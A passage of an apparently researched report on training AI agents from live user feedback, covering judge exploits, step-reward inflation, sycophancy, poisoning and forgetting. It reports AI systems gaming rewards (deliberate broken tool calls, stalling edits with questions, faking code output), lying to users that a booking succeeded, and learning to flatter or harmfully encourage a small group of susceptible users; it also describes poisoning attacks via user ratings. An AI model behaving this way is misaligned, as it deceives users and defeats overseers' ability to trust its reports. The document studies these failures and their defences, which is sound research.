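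new score = old score + β × estimated advantage.

The scores are logits, which a language model converts into probabilities, and β controls the strength of the adjustment. In one task, an agent had to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The model preferred "Catalog" to "Marketing", with scores of 0.90 and 0.70, but past attempts had found the reviews under "Marketing". The adjustment changed the scores to 0.40 and 1.40. If these were the only two options, the probability of clicking "Catalog" would fall from 55% to 27%. Li and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between a higher expected advantage and a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, provided that the advantages are correct.

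An agent using the method with Gemini-2.5-flash tried each task in WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, five times in succession. On the fifth attempt it succeeded 51.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% for an agent without memory and 43.0% for one with past records in its prompt. On two of the sites, adjusting the scores did three to four points better than giving the agent the same retrieved information as text, so some of the benefit comes from how the system uses its memories.

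Li and colleagues also report that the memory-based agent scored 60.0% on a smaller test set at a cost of about $290, while WebRL, a system that trains the weights, scored 46.1% and cost about $9,900. This is weak evidence against weight updates because WebRL used a different base model, Llama-3.1-70B, and trained on other tasks beforehand, while the memory-based agent had already tried each test task several times. When the memory-based agent could use only memories from other tasks, it beat the agent without memory by 1.5 points on GitLab and 18.6 on Reddit, the smallest and largest gains.

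Keeping the weights fixed requires no training, and an operator can delete a bad memory directly. But the method can only choose among actions that the model already proposes, whereas training can make the model propose new ones. It also depends on its evaluator as much as OpenClaw-RL depends on its judge. If the evaluator gives a useless step a high score, the agent will become more likely to repeat that step, even though its weights haven't changed.

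## How does a model learn to exploit its judge?

How much a judge's mistakes harm training depends less on how often they occur than on whether they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose an agent's honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, and a judge passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures. The judge then passes

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

of all attempts. If its mistakes are random, the agent can't do anything to bring on a lucky pass, so the only way to pass more often is to succeed more often. The mistakes mostly slow learning.

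Suppose the agent occasionally does something useless that the judge passes 95% of the time, such as confidently summarising an edit it never made. If the baseline is the average pass rate of 0.66, the useless summary has an average advantage of 0.95 − 0.66 = +0.29, while a real success has 0.90 − 0.66 = +0.24. Training therefore reinforces the summary more strongly than it reinforces good work. The table shows what happens as the agent does this more often, if the judge and the quality of the honest attempts stay the same.

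| Attempts that use the useless summary | Judge's pass rate | Real success rate | Failures that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 60% | 30% |
| 10% | 69% | 54% | 44% |
| 50% | 81% | 30% | 76% |
| 90% | 92% | 6% | 92% |

An operator who saw only the judge's pass rate would think the agent was improving. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when a judge makes random errors, learning depends on the gap between its pass rates for good and bad work. Learning slows as the gap shrinks, stops when it is zero, and reverses when it is negative. For this agent, the gap starts at 60 percentage points and ends slightly below zero, although nobody has changed the judge.

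Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of mistake by adding faults to a program that checked a model's answers to sums with decimals. When the program failed correct answers or passed wrong ones at random, training took longer but usually reached about the same accuracy. When it passed every answer that contained a particular word, the outcome depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model mostly put the word in front of its normal working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With "python", the model learned to write code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the program had no faults.

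The damage depended on how often the model already used the word and how much the word raised its score. The checker's error rate before training did not predict the damage. The model didn't learn a trick that worked only half the time. This is a problem for a company with many users, because the large batches that average out random errors also contain more instances of rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses would turn up about 250 times in 25 million.

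Random errors can also do harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained with the wrong reward on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

Language-model judges make systematic mistakes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many of them pass answers with almost no content, and Gupta and Joshi cite training runs in which policies learned to give such answers on their own and stopped solving the problems. In one test, nine leading models shared so many errors that their combined votes were only about as informative as two independent votes. A judge can also become less reliable as the policy improves. One checker caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

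### Cursor's two cases

Cursor has described two exploits from Composer's live training. In each, the model avoided a bad score without doing better work.

The first involved broken tool calls. Composer sometimes writes a call that the tool can't process, and Cursor's pipeline originally discarded those examples. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to write a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because it would then never receive a negative reward.

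The broken calls could spread without earning a positive reward. Suppose Composer succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time and gets +1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt scores −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts at such tasks less likely. Since the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1, the broken call becomes more likely even though it is left out of the training data. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the problem.

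This exploit would work even with a perfect judge, because the flaw was in how the examples were chosen. OpenClaw-RL also discards turns that score 0 and produce no hint, so its agent could in principle learn to answer hard requests in ways that leave the judge undecided.

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, which Jackson and colleagues don't explain, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor caught the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise Composer's behaviour, but hasn't published the new formula.

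Tab's reward also makes doing nothing safer than a risky edit, but in Tab this is intentional. A Composer user has asked for an edit and still needs it after answering the model's question, so if the reward makes asking safe, the model can leave the edit undone.

### Do real users expose exploits?

Jackson and colleagues say that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but also more likely to be caught. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users trying to get something done will object, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model.

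The last point is true but is not very reassuring, because reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. Cursor's cases give the rest of the argument only partial support. A user might well have complained about a broken tool call, but the complaint couldn't lower Composer's score while the pipeline was discarding the example. A clarifying question can look reasonable to each person who receives one. The problem was visible only in the overall editing rate, and Cursor found it because it was monitoring that rate. The two published cases also can't show how many exploits went unnoticed.

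Simulations can expose exploits too, if the developer has an answer key and keeps it out of the reward. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models on a PRM's scores and separately recorded whether the final answers were correct. This record, which a live system usually lacks, let them see when the PRM's scores kept rising but the answers got worse.

Real users probably catch failures that appear quickly, such as a program that won't start. They are less likely to catch a bug that appears a month later, and the agent may also learn to flatter or manipulate them. Cursor's argument is therefore plausible for some exploits, but the company has not tested it by comparing how many hacks its users and its simulations catch.

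### Collecting reward one step at a time

Step scores create another way to cheat, because a policy can earn more reward by taking more steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a small model that solved mathematics problems. The model received 5 points for a correct answer, plus a PRM score between 0 and 1 for each step. It learned to add many short steps, some of them just one word or an emoji. In one example, useless steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20. At 0.15 each, 34 such steps would add 5.1 points, which is more than the reward for a correct answer.

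The researchers tested two ways to limit the total reward. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.97 gets 0 and one that scores 0.2 gets −0.7, so extra steps can't raise the total. *Delta* subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets 0. In a four-step solution whose first three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The total is 0.9, the first step's score, and adding more steps after the first doesn't change it.

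| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.2% after the first pass through the data |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Both methods prevented the collapse. But even with both in use, training with step scores outperformed training on correct answers alone by less than one percentage point.

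Cheng and colleagues proposed a different remedy, PURE, which judges a solution by its worst step. In the usual method, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and every later step gets 0. The table applies both rules to the agent that deleted an unrelated line in step 3 while renaming a setting. It shows the credits before the trainer subtracts any baseline.

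| Step | Judge's score | Sum of this score and later ones | Worst-step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the old name | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| 2. Open the configuration file | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Edit the configuration file | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4. Edit the other two files | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| 5. Run the tests | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The sum gives the bad edit positive credit because two good steps follow it. The sum can also grow without limit as the agent adds steps, while the worst-step credit can't exceed the highest score for a single step.

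Cheng and colleagues compared summed scores with worst-step credit on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The sum rewarded the model for thinking about how to solve a problem and penalised mistakes in solving it, so the model learned to think about problems without solving them. With worst-step credit, the model averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, up from 39.5% before training. Training on correct answers alone gave 48.3% and took about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

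Worst-step credit delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At step 270, the PRM's scores rose sharply while correct answers became rarer, because the model had begun to give empty or irrelevant replies. Cheng and colleagues saw this whenever they relied on the PRM alone. Adding a verifiable reward for 10% of the problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy across five benchmarks to 53.3%. Almost all of that increase came from AMC23, and the average of the other four rose only from about 45% to 46%. Two other models gained 2 and 3 points from the same change. The verifiable reward therefore seems more useful for keeping training stable than for raising accuracy.

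Even a verifiable reward can miss an exploit. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in another run, the model started writing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still marked correct. Training collapsed within five updates. They tried giving those solutions zero reward, but the model shifted to kinds of repetition their detector missed.

Worst-step credit probably suits mathematics better than it suits agents. One false step can invalidate a proof, but an agent can open the wrong file, notice, and still finish the job. PURE would penalise the mistake and give the recovery no credit.

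Averaging the step scores doesn't remove the incentive to add steps. If good steps score +1 and bad steps score -1, a five-step solution with one bad step averages 0.6, and adding five harmless steps that each score +1 raises the average to 0.8. *ScalePRM* (2025) found this kind of inflation when the average step score made up 40% of the reward. Longer solutions also made the PRM miss more errors. A different formula, which divided the step rewards by the number of steps, led the model to put everything in a single step. SeekJudge also rewards the average step score, although its rubric includes a check for redundant steps.

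### Step scores in agent training

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested step scores in long agent tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. They combined step scores with an outcome reward much as OpenClaw-RL does, but gave the step scores half the weight. Depending on the task, a separate model or a program scored the finished work.

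| Training reward | Overall score | Score on the longest task type | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and step scores | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Step scores phased out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

At first, the agent learned useful habits from the step scores, such as looking at more frames before editing. After update 30, the step scores kept rising while the outcome scores fell. The agent went on gathering evidence and often delivered no result. Each look at the footage could be reasonable on its own, so a judge that scored one step at a time had little basis for giving it a low score.

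Phasing out the step scores between updates 20 and 30 kept most of the early benefit. The scores helped most on the longest task type, where attempts mixed many good and bad steps. But Zhao and colleagues chose the schedule after seeing when the original run went wrong. A live system has no planned last update. To continue without step scores, it would need a reliable outcome reward, which most live requests don't provide.

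*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a narrower remedy for an agent exploit. If a judge rewards the agent for repeatedly fixing and retesting its work, the agent can earn that reward by rerunning the same test command. The researchers added small programs that look for known tricks, including repeated commands and commands that do nothing. A step that uses one gets −1 and any other step gets 0, so the agent can't earn extra reward from these checks. The checks blocked most of the common tricks, but they can only catch patterns already listed.

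A model can also learn to exploit a trained PRM. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) used one to score each turn between cooperating models, and the system collapsed after 30 training steps. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which 43% of the reward a policy had gained from a PRM disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers, which means much of the gain came from wording. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that outcome rewards can work better than PRMs in reinforcement learning, although PRMs are often better at choosing among finished solutions. Outcome rewards are the best-supported protection in these experiments, but their value depends on a check that the policy can't easily fool.

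### When more training makes the work worse

*Over-optimisation* is training against an imperfect reward for so long that the real quality of the work starts to fall. At first, scores from both the judge and a better evaluator may rise. Later, the judge's scores keep rising while the better evaluator's fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proposed formulas for this pattern in reward models that output a number.

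Language-model judges that write out their reasoning show the same pattern. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A copy of each model served as its judge, as in OpenClaw-RL's personal-agent experiment. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and provided the better evaluation.

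Over-optimisation began within a few hundred training steps, and the exact point varied between runs with identical data. Even when Ye and Benton stopped at the last checkpoint before the expert's scores fell, training on the copied judge produced only 8% as much improvement in stories, and 39% as much in research plans, as training directly on the expert's scores. They also found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

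Unlike these copied judges, OpenClaw-RL's judge sees the user's reaction, which contains information the policy didn't have. That should make some exploits harder, but it doesn't help when the user is satisfied with bad work. The published experiment stops once the agent has learned the user's preferences, so it can't show what would happen over months of training.

### Retraining the judge on fresh grades

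An operator can try to keep up with the policy by asking an expert to grade its latest work and updating the judge to match. Old grades are less useful for this because they don't cover tricks the policy has learned since. Ye and Benton tested two ways to update the judge. One was to rewrite its prompt, for example by adding a rubric based on the expert's comments. The other was to fine-tune its weights on the expert's written grades every few hundred steps.

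| Judge update | Stories: share of possible improvement | Stories: savings in expert grades | Plans: share of possible improvement | Plans: savings in expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rubrics in the prompt | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, fewer grades | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, most grades | 100% | Three times fewer | 100% | Less than 10 times fewer |

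The savings are relative to having the expert grade every training sample. Rewriting the rubric helped the story judge mainly the first time, and didn't help the research judge at all compared with its original prompt. Fine-tuning worked much better, provided the judge learned from the expert's comments. When Ye and Benton trained a judge only to predict the expert's numerical scores, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update, despite the larger set of grades.

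Of the fine-tuning runs that achieved the full improvement on research plans, the one that used the fewest expert grades started with 3,000 and added 1,500 after every 250 training steps. If a human took ten minutes to write each grade, the first set would take 500 hours and each new set another 250. Ye and Benton also needed on the order of 1,000 grades just to measure reliably how well the judge agreed with the expert. Even good agreement at that point didn't guarantee that further training would help.

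The results may look better than they would with a human expert, because the expert was a language model, which can grade thousands of stories without getting tired. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. They used the same expert to update the judge and to measure success, so an exploit that fooled the expert would count as an improvement. When they trained directly on the expert's scores for long enough, the models' outputs lost their variety, and the researchers had to stop the runs by hand.

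A company like Cursor could plausibly pay programmers to grade a sample of Composer's work. This is harder for a personal agent, because an outside expert may not know whether a particular teacher wants warm or blunt comments. The teacher would have to grade much of the agent's work herself.

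## How can users change what the model learns?

OpenClaw-RL's judge relies on the user's next message, so training reinforces whatever gets a pleased reply. That is usually good work, but it can also be flattery or a false claim of success.

Users have a more direct influence when the trainer also learns from the wording of their replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies SDPO, the self-distillation method, to users' follow-up messages. If a follow-up is unrelated to the previous answer, such as a sudden arithmetic question, the advantages are close to zero and the weights hardly change. This does not protect the model from relevant messages that are mistaken or dishonest.

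Honest users may want incompatible things. Users may also approve a bad answer because they enjoy it or can't see what is wrong with it. A few may give false feedback on purpose. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

### When honest users disagree

When users send identical requests but want different things, a shared model learns to give the answers preferred by whichever group supplies more feedback. Suppose 60 of a coding agent's users want short answers, 40 want explanations, and each replies once a day. If a satisfied reply scores +1 and a dissatisfied one −1, a short answer averages 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and a long one averages −0.2, so everyone gets short answers.

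But the trainer gives each reply equal weight, so users who write more often have more influence. If the 40 users who want explanations write twice as often, they supply 80 of the 140 daily replies, and the average score for a short answer falls to about −0.14. The model then learns to give everyone long answers, although most users want short ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem with user approval when it updated GPT-4o, a model available to the some 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

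OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

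Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.88 to 0.74. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70.

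OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update because the users had reacted well. The user trial was poorly suited to exposing sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn.

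The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response to its behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

OpenAI trained, tested and released one candidate as a batch update, so the weights did not keep changing in response to live ratings. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the case is only weak evidence of how much harm the ratings did. It does show that such a problem can take time to notice, since OpenAI needed about two days after the full release. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, as many as nine more versions could come out in that time, each trained on reactions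 to earlier ones.

### Learning which users to flatter

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They collected conversations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a language model give each one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, trained Llama on the ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model.

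In one setting, the agent tried to book a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the agent learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful habit and approved of answers that encouraged it. The original model almost always gave responsible answers, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

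Most real users wouldn't reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reran the second setting with only some of the users susceptible. Even when just 2% were, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else appropriately. It told them apart by cues in the user descriptions, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those cues too.

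To see why such a small group matters, suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone honest advice earns 98 approvals, while a harmful model that encourages those two users and is honest with the rest earns 100 and so scores two points higher on user satisfaction.

Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the habit setting, although they improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the agent from lying, but the agent learned instead to talk users out of booking,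 for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

The veto model recognised most of the harmful conversations about habits and politics, but the agent still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and none when only 2% of users were susceptible. A test that doesn't include the cues those users give is unlikely to find behaviour that depends on those cues.

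The experiment shows that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit a small group of users, even if no one intends it. It can't show how often this would happen with real people, because the researchers designed their simulated users to give exploitable feedback. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

### Do real people reward agreement?

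*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. People preferred the sycophantic answers, so training on their approval could make models more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this can happen with a related method, training on human comparisons. If people often choose answers that accept a false premise, a reward model can learn to reward agreement in general, and training then makes the language model agree more.

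But agreeing with the user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the user's claim was valid before deciding whether agreement was a fault. The paper examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. The table shows the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

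| Data | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is appropriate. Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, is the closest of the three to live feedback, and it shows by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. This is a reason for concern about live ratings, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test what a model trained on these choices would learn.

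The researchers also trained a language model on a judge's scores. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write scoring instructions for them. Some of the instructions rewarded answers that validated the user's views. After 1,000 steps, a model with three billion parameters agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when the instructions emphasised these values, 36.9% when they favoured the opposite, and 37.9% when the judge was neutral. The gap between the two sets of instructions grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500, and was still growing when training ended. With 20 randomly selected values, the instructions sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

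Personal information in the prompt had a larger effect, even without training. Adding a short profile of the user immediately before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A deployed agent that keeps notes about its users may therefore give the judge more flattering answers to score. If users like those answers, the next update could build this tendency into the weights.

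### When training rewards changing the users

An agent can also get better ratings if its users become easier to please. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. For a deployed agent, the inputs include who uses it and what they want.

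An agent's approval rate can rise because dissatisfied users leave, even if its answers don't improve. Suppose an agent has 60 easy-going users who approve of 90% of its answers and 40 demanding users who approve of 60%. If everyone uses it equally often, its approval rate is 78%. If 30 of the demanding users stop using it, the rate rises to about 86%. The agent could also change the preferences of the users who stay. In the 2025 sycophancy study, even brief conversations with sycophantic models made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a personalised system could gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions.

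Whether training reinforces such changes depends on how far into the future an answer's effects count toward its reward. OpenClaw-RL's personal agent gets a separate score for each answer, so an answer gets no credit for making the user easier to please next month. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive like this *hidden*, because changing the users would raise later scores but the learner behaves as if it wouldn't.

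Researchers tested how an incentive can stop being hidden, using a game in which an agent repeatedly plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns the agent half a point more now but one point less in the next round. The researchers wanted the agent to consider only the present reward and therefore defect, and simple learners did. They then trained many learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners often began to cooperate, giving up reward now for more later, even though each learner's own training rule still counted only the present reward.

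In a simulated news service, the same selection process improved predictions of what readers would click. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of people using the service change faster. The simulation assumed that recommendations affect readers, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a real product.

A company that compares versions of an agent by several weeks of user satisfaction and keeps the best runs a similar selection process. It could choose a version that drove away dissatisfied users, even if training scored each reply separately. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between environments so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

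### Deliberate corruption

In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because hostile users had led it to post offensive messages, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts. *Poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a system learns. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), researchers added poisoned examples to the human preference data used to train a reward model. The reward model then strongly favoured the kind of answer the attacker wanted, and the language model trained with it learned the same preference. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites evidence that poisoning as little as 0.01% of preference data measurably shifts a model's behaviour, and that larger models are not reliably more resistant.

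In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with only an ordinary user's access, who could write prompts and rate the answers but could not insert examples directly into the training set. They simulated the attack on models of about seven billion parameters, mixing the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback. They then asked the models plain questions that another user might ask, without the attacker's wording.

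With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In open-ended programming tasks, 60% of its solutions contained a security flaw that the attacker had promoted. Its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so an operator relying on such a test would have missed the attack.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. For false financial news, mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the weights in one direction, while ordinary feedback pushes in many unrelated directions and so does little to cancel their effect.

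The attack was much weaker in other conditions. The false claims had little effect on the model's answers to open-ended questions about the invented animal or the financial news. Even poisoning 5,000 of 10,000 examples affected only 16% of those answers. Most experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the false statement appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones.

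A small company's shared adapter, trained on a few thousand samples, is reasonably close to these experiments. Cursor's Tab is not close, because 100 poisoned samples would be at most one in every 250,000 samples in a cycle, far below the 1% share that Hillel and colleagues tested. A judge that checked the facts might also refuse to reward a false statement, but one that relied on the attacker's thanks would reward it.

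Users can cause similar damage by accident. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes how ordinary conversations can gradually distort the information a personal agent stores and change how it handles security. Its proposed defence, StateGuard, checks each change to the stored information and reverses dangerous ones. Changes to weights are harder to check and reverse individually, because one update combines the effects of many conversations.

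### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Conflicting preferences | Approval of bad answers | Deliberate corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on samples per user | Stops frequent users from outvoting others | Little help if many users like the same bad answers | Attacker needs more accounts or more time |
| Separate adapters | Each user gets a suitable model | May make it worse | Damage stays in the attacker's own adapter |
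| Outlier checks | May discount honest minorities | Miss popular flattery | Can catch unusual or coordinated feedback |
| Delayed use of data | Little help | Helps if the fault comes to light in time | Allows time to find fake accounts |

A limit on how many samples each user can contribute is easy to add, but an attacker can get around it by using more accounts. If an attack needs 100 samples and each account can contribute two a day, an attacker with 50 accounts can finish in one day instead of 50. The limit therefore works best where accounts are hard to create, such as in a company that gives each employee one account.

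Separate adapters offer the strongest protection for other users, but the weakest for a user whose own feedback rewards harmful answers. Other users' ratings can offset that feedback in a shared model, but a personal adapter learns only from that user's ratings. Williams and colleagues expect user-specific adapters to worsen the manipulation they observed.

Recommendation systems already use outlier checks. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how likely a user is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious users less influence in training. For a coding agent, such a check might flag 50 new accounts that all praise the same insecure pattern, but it might also flag a security expert who complains about a pattern that everybody else accepts.

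Delaying the score would help with the false flight booking, because the user eventually finds out that there is no ticket. However, the sample becomes stale during the wait, and some faults are never discovered. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI proposed a different remedy, saying that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But a reward for satisfaction over several months can also reward an agent for making its users more dependent or less demanding. Waiting to check whether one answer was right avoids most of that risk, because the later evidence is about the answer rather than how the user feels.

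### Private information in shared weights

Wang and colleagues use confidential access keys and separate sessions to keep each user's conversations private from other users. These measures don't control what a shared model learns from those conversations, and Hillel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recovered training data from language models.

The risk of the model learning private information depends on the training method. Training on scores alone changes the probabilities of the agent's own words, so a password in a user's message is at risk mainly if the agent repeats it. Self-distillation, however, can teach the model the content of the user's reply. Suppose a user writes, "No, the client is Marta Ruiz, and she owes 4,000 euros." With this reply in its context, the teacher assigns a high probability to the name and the amount, and training pushes the student to produce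 them without the reply. A single update may have little effect, but reusing the same rollout many times increases the risk. It is an open question how much of this information another user could extract.

An operator can delete a conversation from its logs immediately. To remove the conversation's influence from shared weights with certainty, the operator would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the later training without it. If the user has a personal adapter, the operator can delete the whole adapter. An adapter shared within a company keeps the information from outsiders, but a payroll clerk's corrections may contain information her colleagues shouldn't see.

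## What does the model forget as it learns?

A language model uses one set of weights for everything it does, so an update that improves one ability can damage another. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. An agent that learns during deployment is prone to it because its users' tasks require only some of the abilities it had at release, so the trainer gets no feedback on the rest.

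### How one task interferes with another

Suppose two weights affect an agent's Python and SQL scores. Raising the first by 1 adds 3 points to the Python score and takes 1 point from the SQL score. Raising the second by 1 adds 1 point to Python and 2 to SQL. The trainer changes each weight by a tenth of its total effect on the tasks in the batch.

| Tasks in the batch | First weight | Second weight | Python score | SQL score |
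|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python only | +0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Python and SQL | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

When the batch contains only Python tasks, the trainer has no sign that the model is getting worse at SQL. A loss of 0.1 points from one update is too small to notice, but a firm that uses the agent only for Python will cause hundreds of similar updates. The model could lose its ability to refuse dangerous requests in the same way. Adding SQL tasks to the batch reduces the gain in Python by only 0.1 points, and the model improves at SQL instead of getting worse.

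Training can harm a model's performance on related tasks more than on unrelated ones. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with SDPO, the self-distillation method, and tested it on other subjects. Its score on one test of tool calls rose from 76.3% to 77.7%, but its score fell from 62.9% to 58.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 81.6% to 74.5% on logic puzzles. Across their training runs, scores fell most on tasks that were moderately similar to the training data. The researchers suggest that training changes how the model handles these tasks, but that the tasks are too different from the training data to benefit. If this is also true of coding agents, months of updates from Python work may harm a model's performance on SQL more than on translation.

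### Measuring forgetting

To measure forgetting in CLaaS, Fallah and colleagues saved a checkpoint after the agent had trained on each of five groups of scenarios, and tested every checkpoint on every group. Let K be the number of groups, and M(j,k) the success rate on group k of the checkpoint saved after group j. Then

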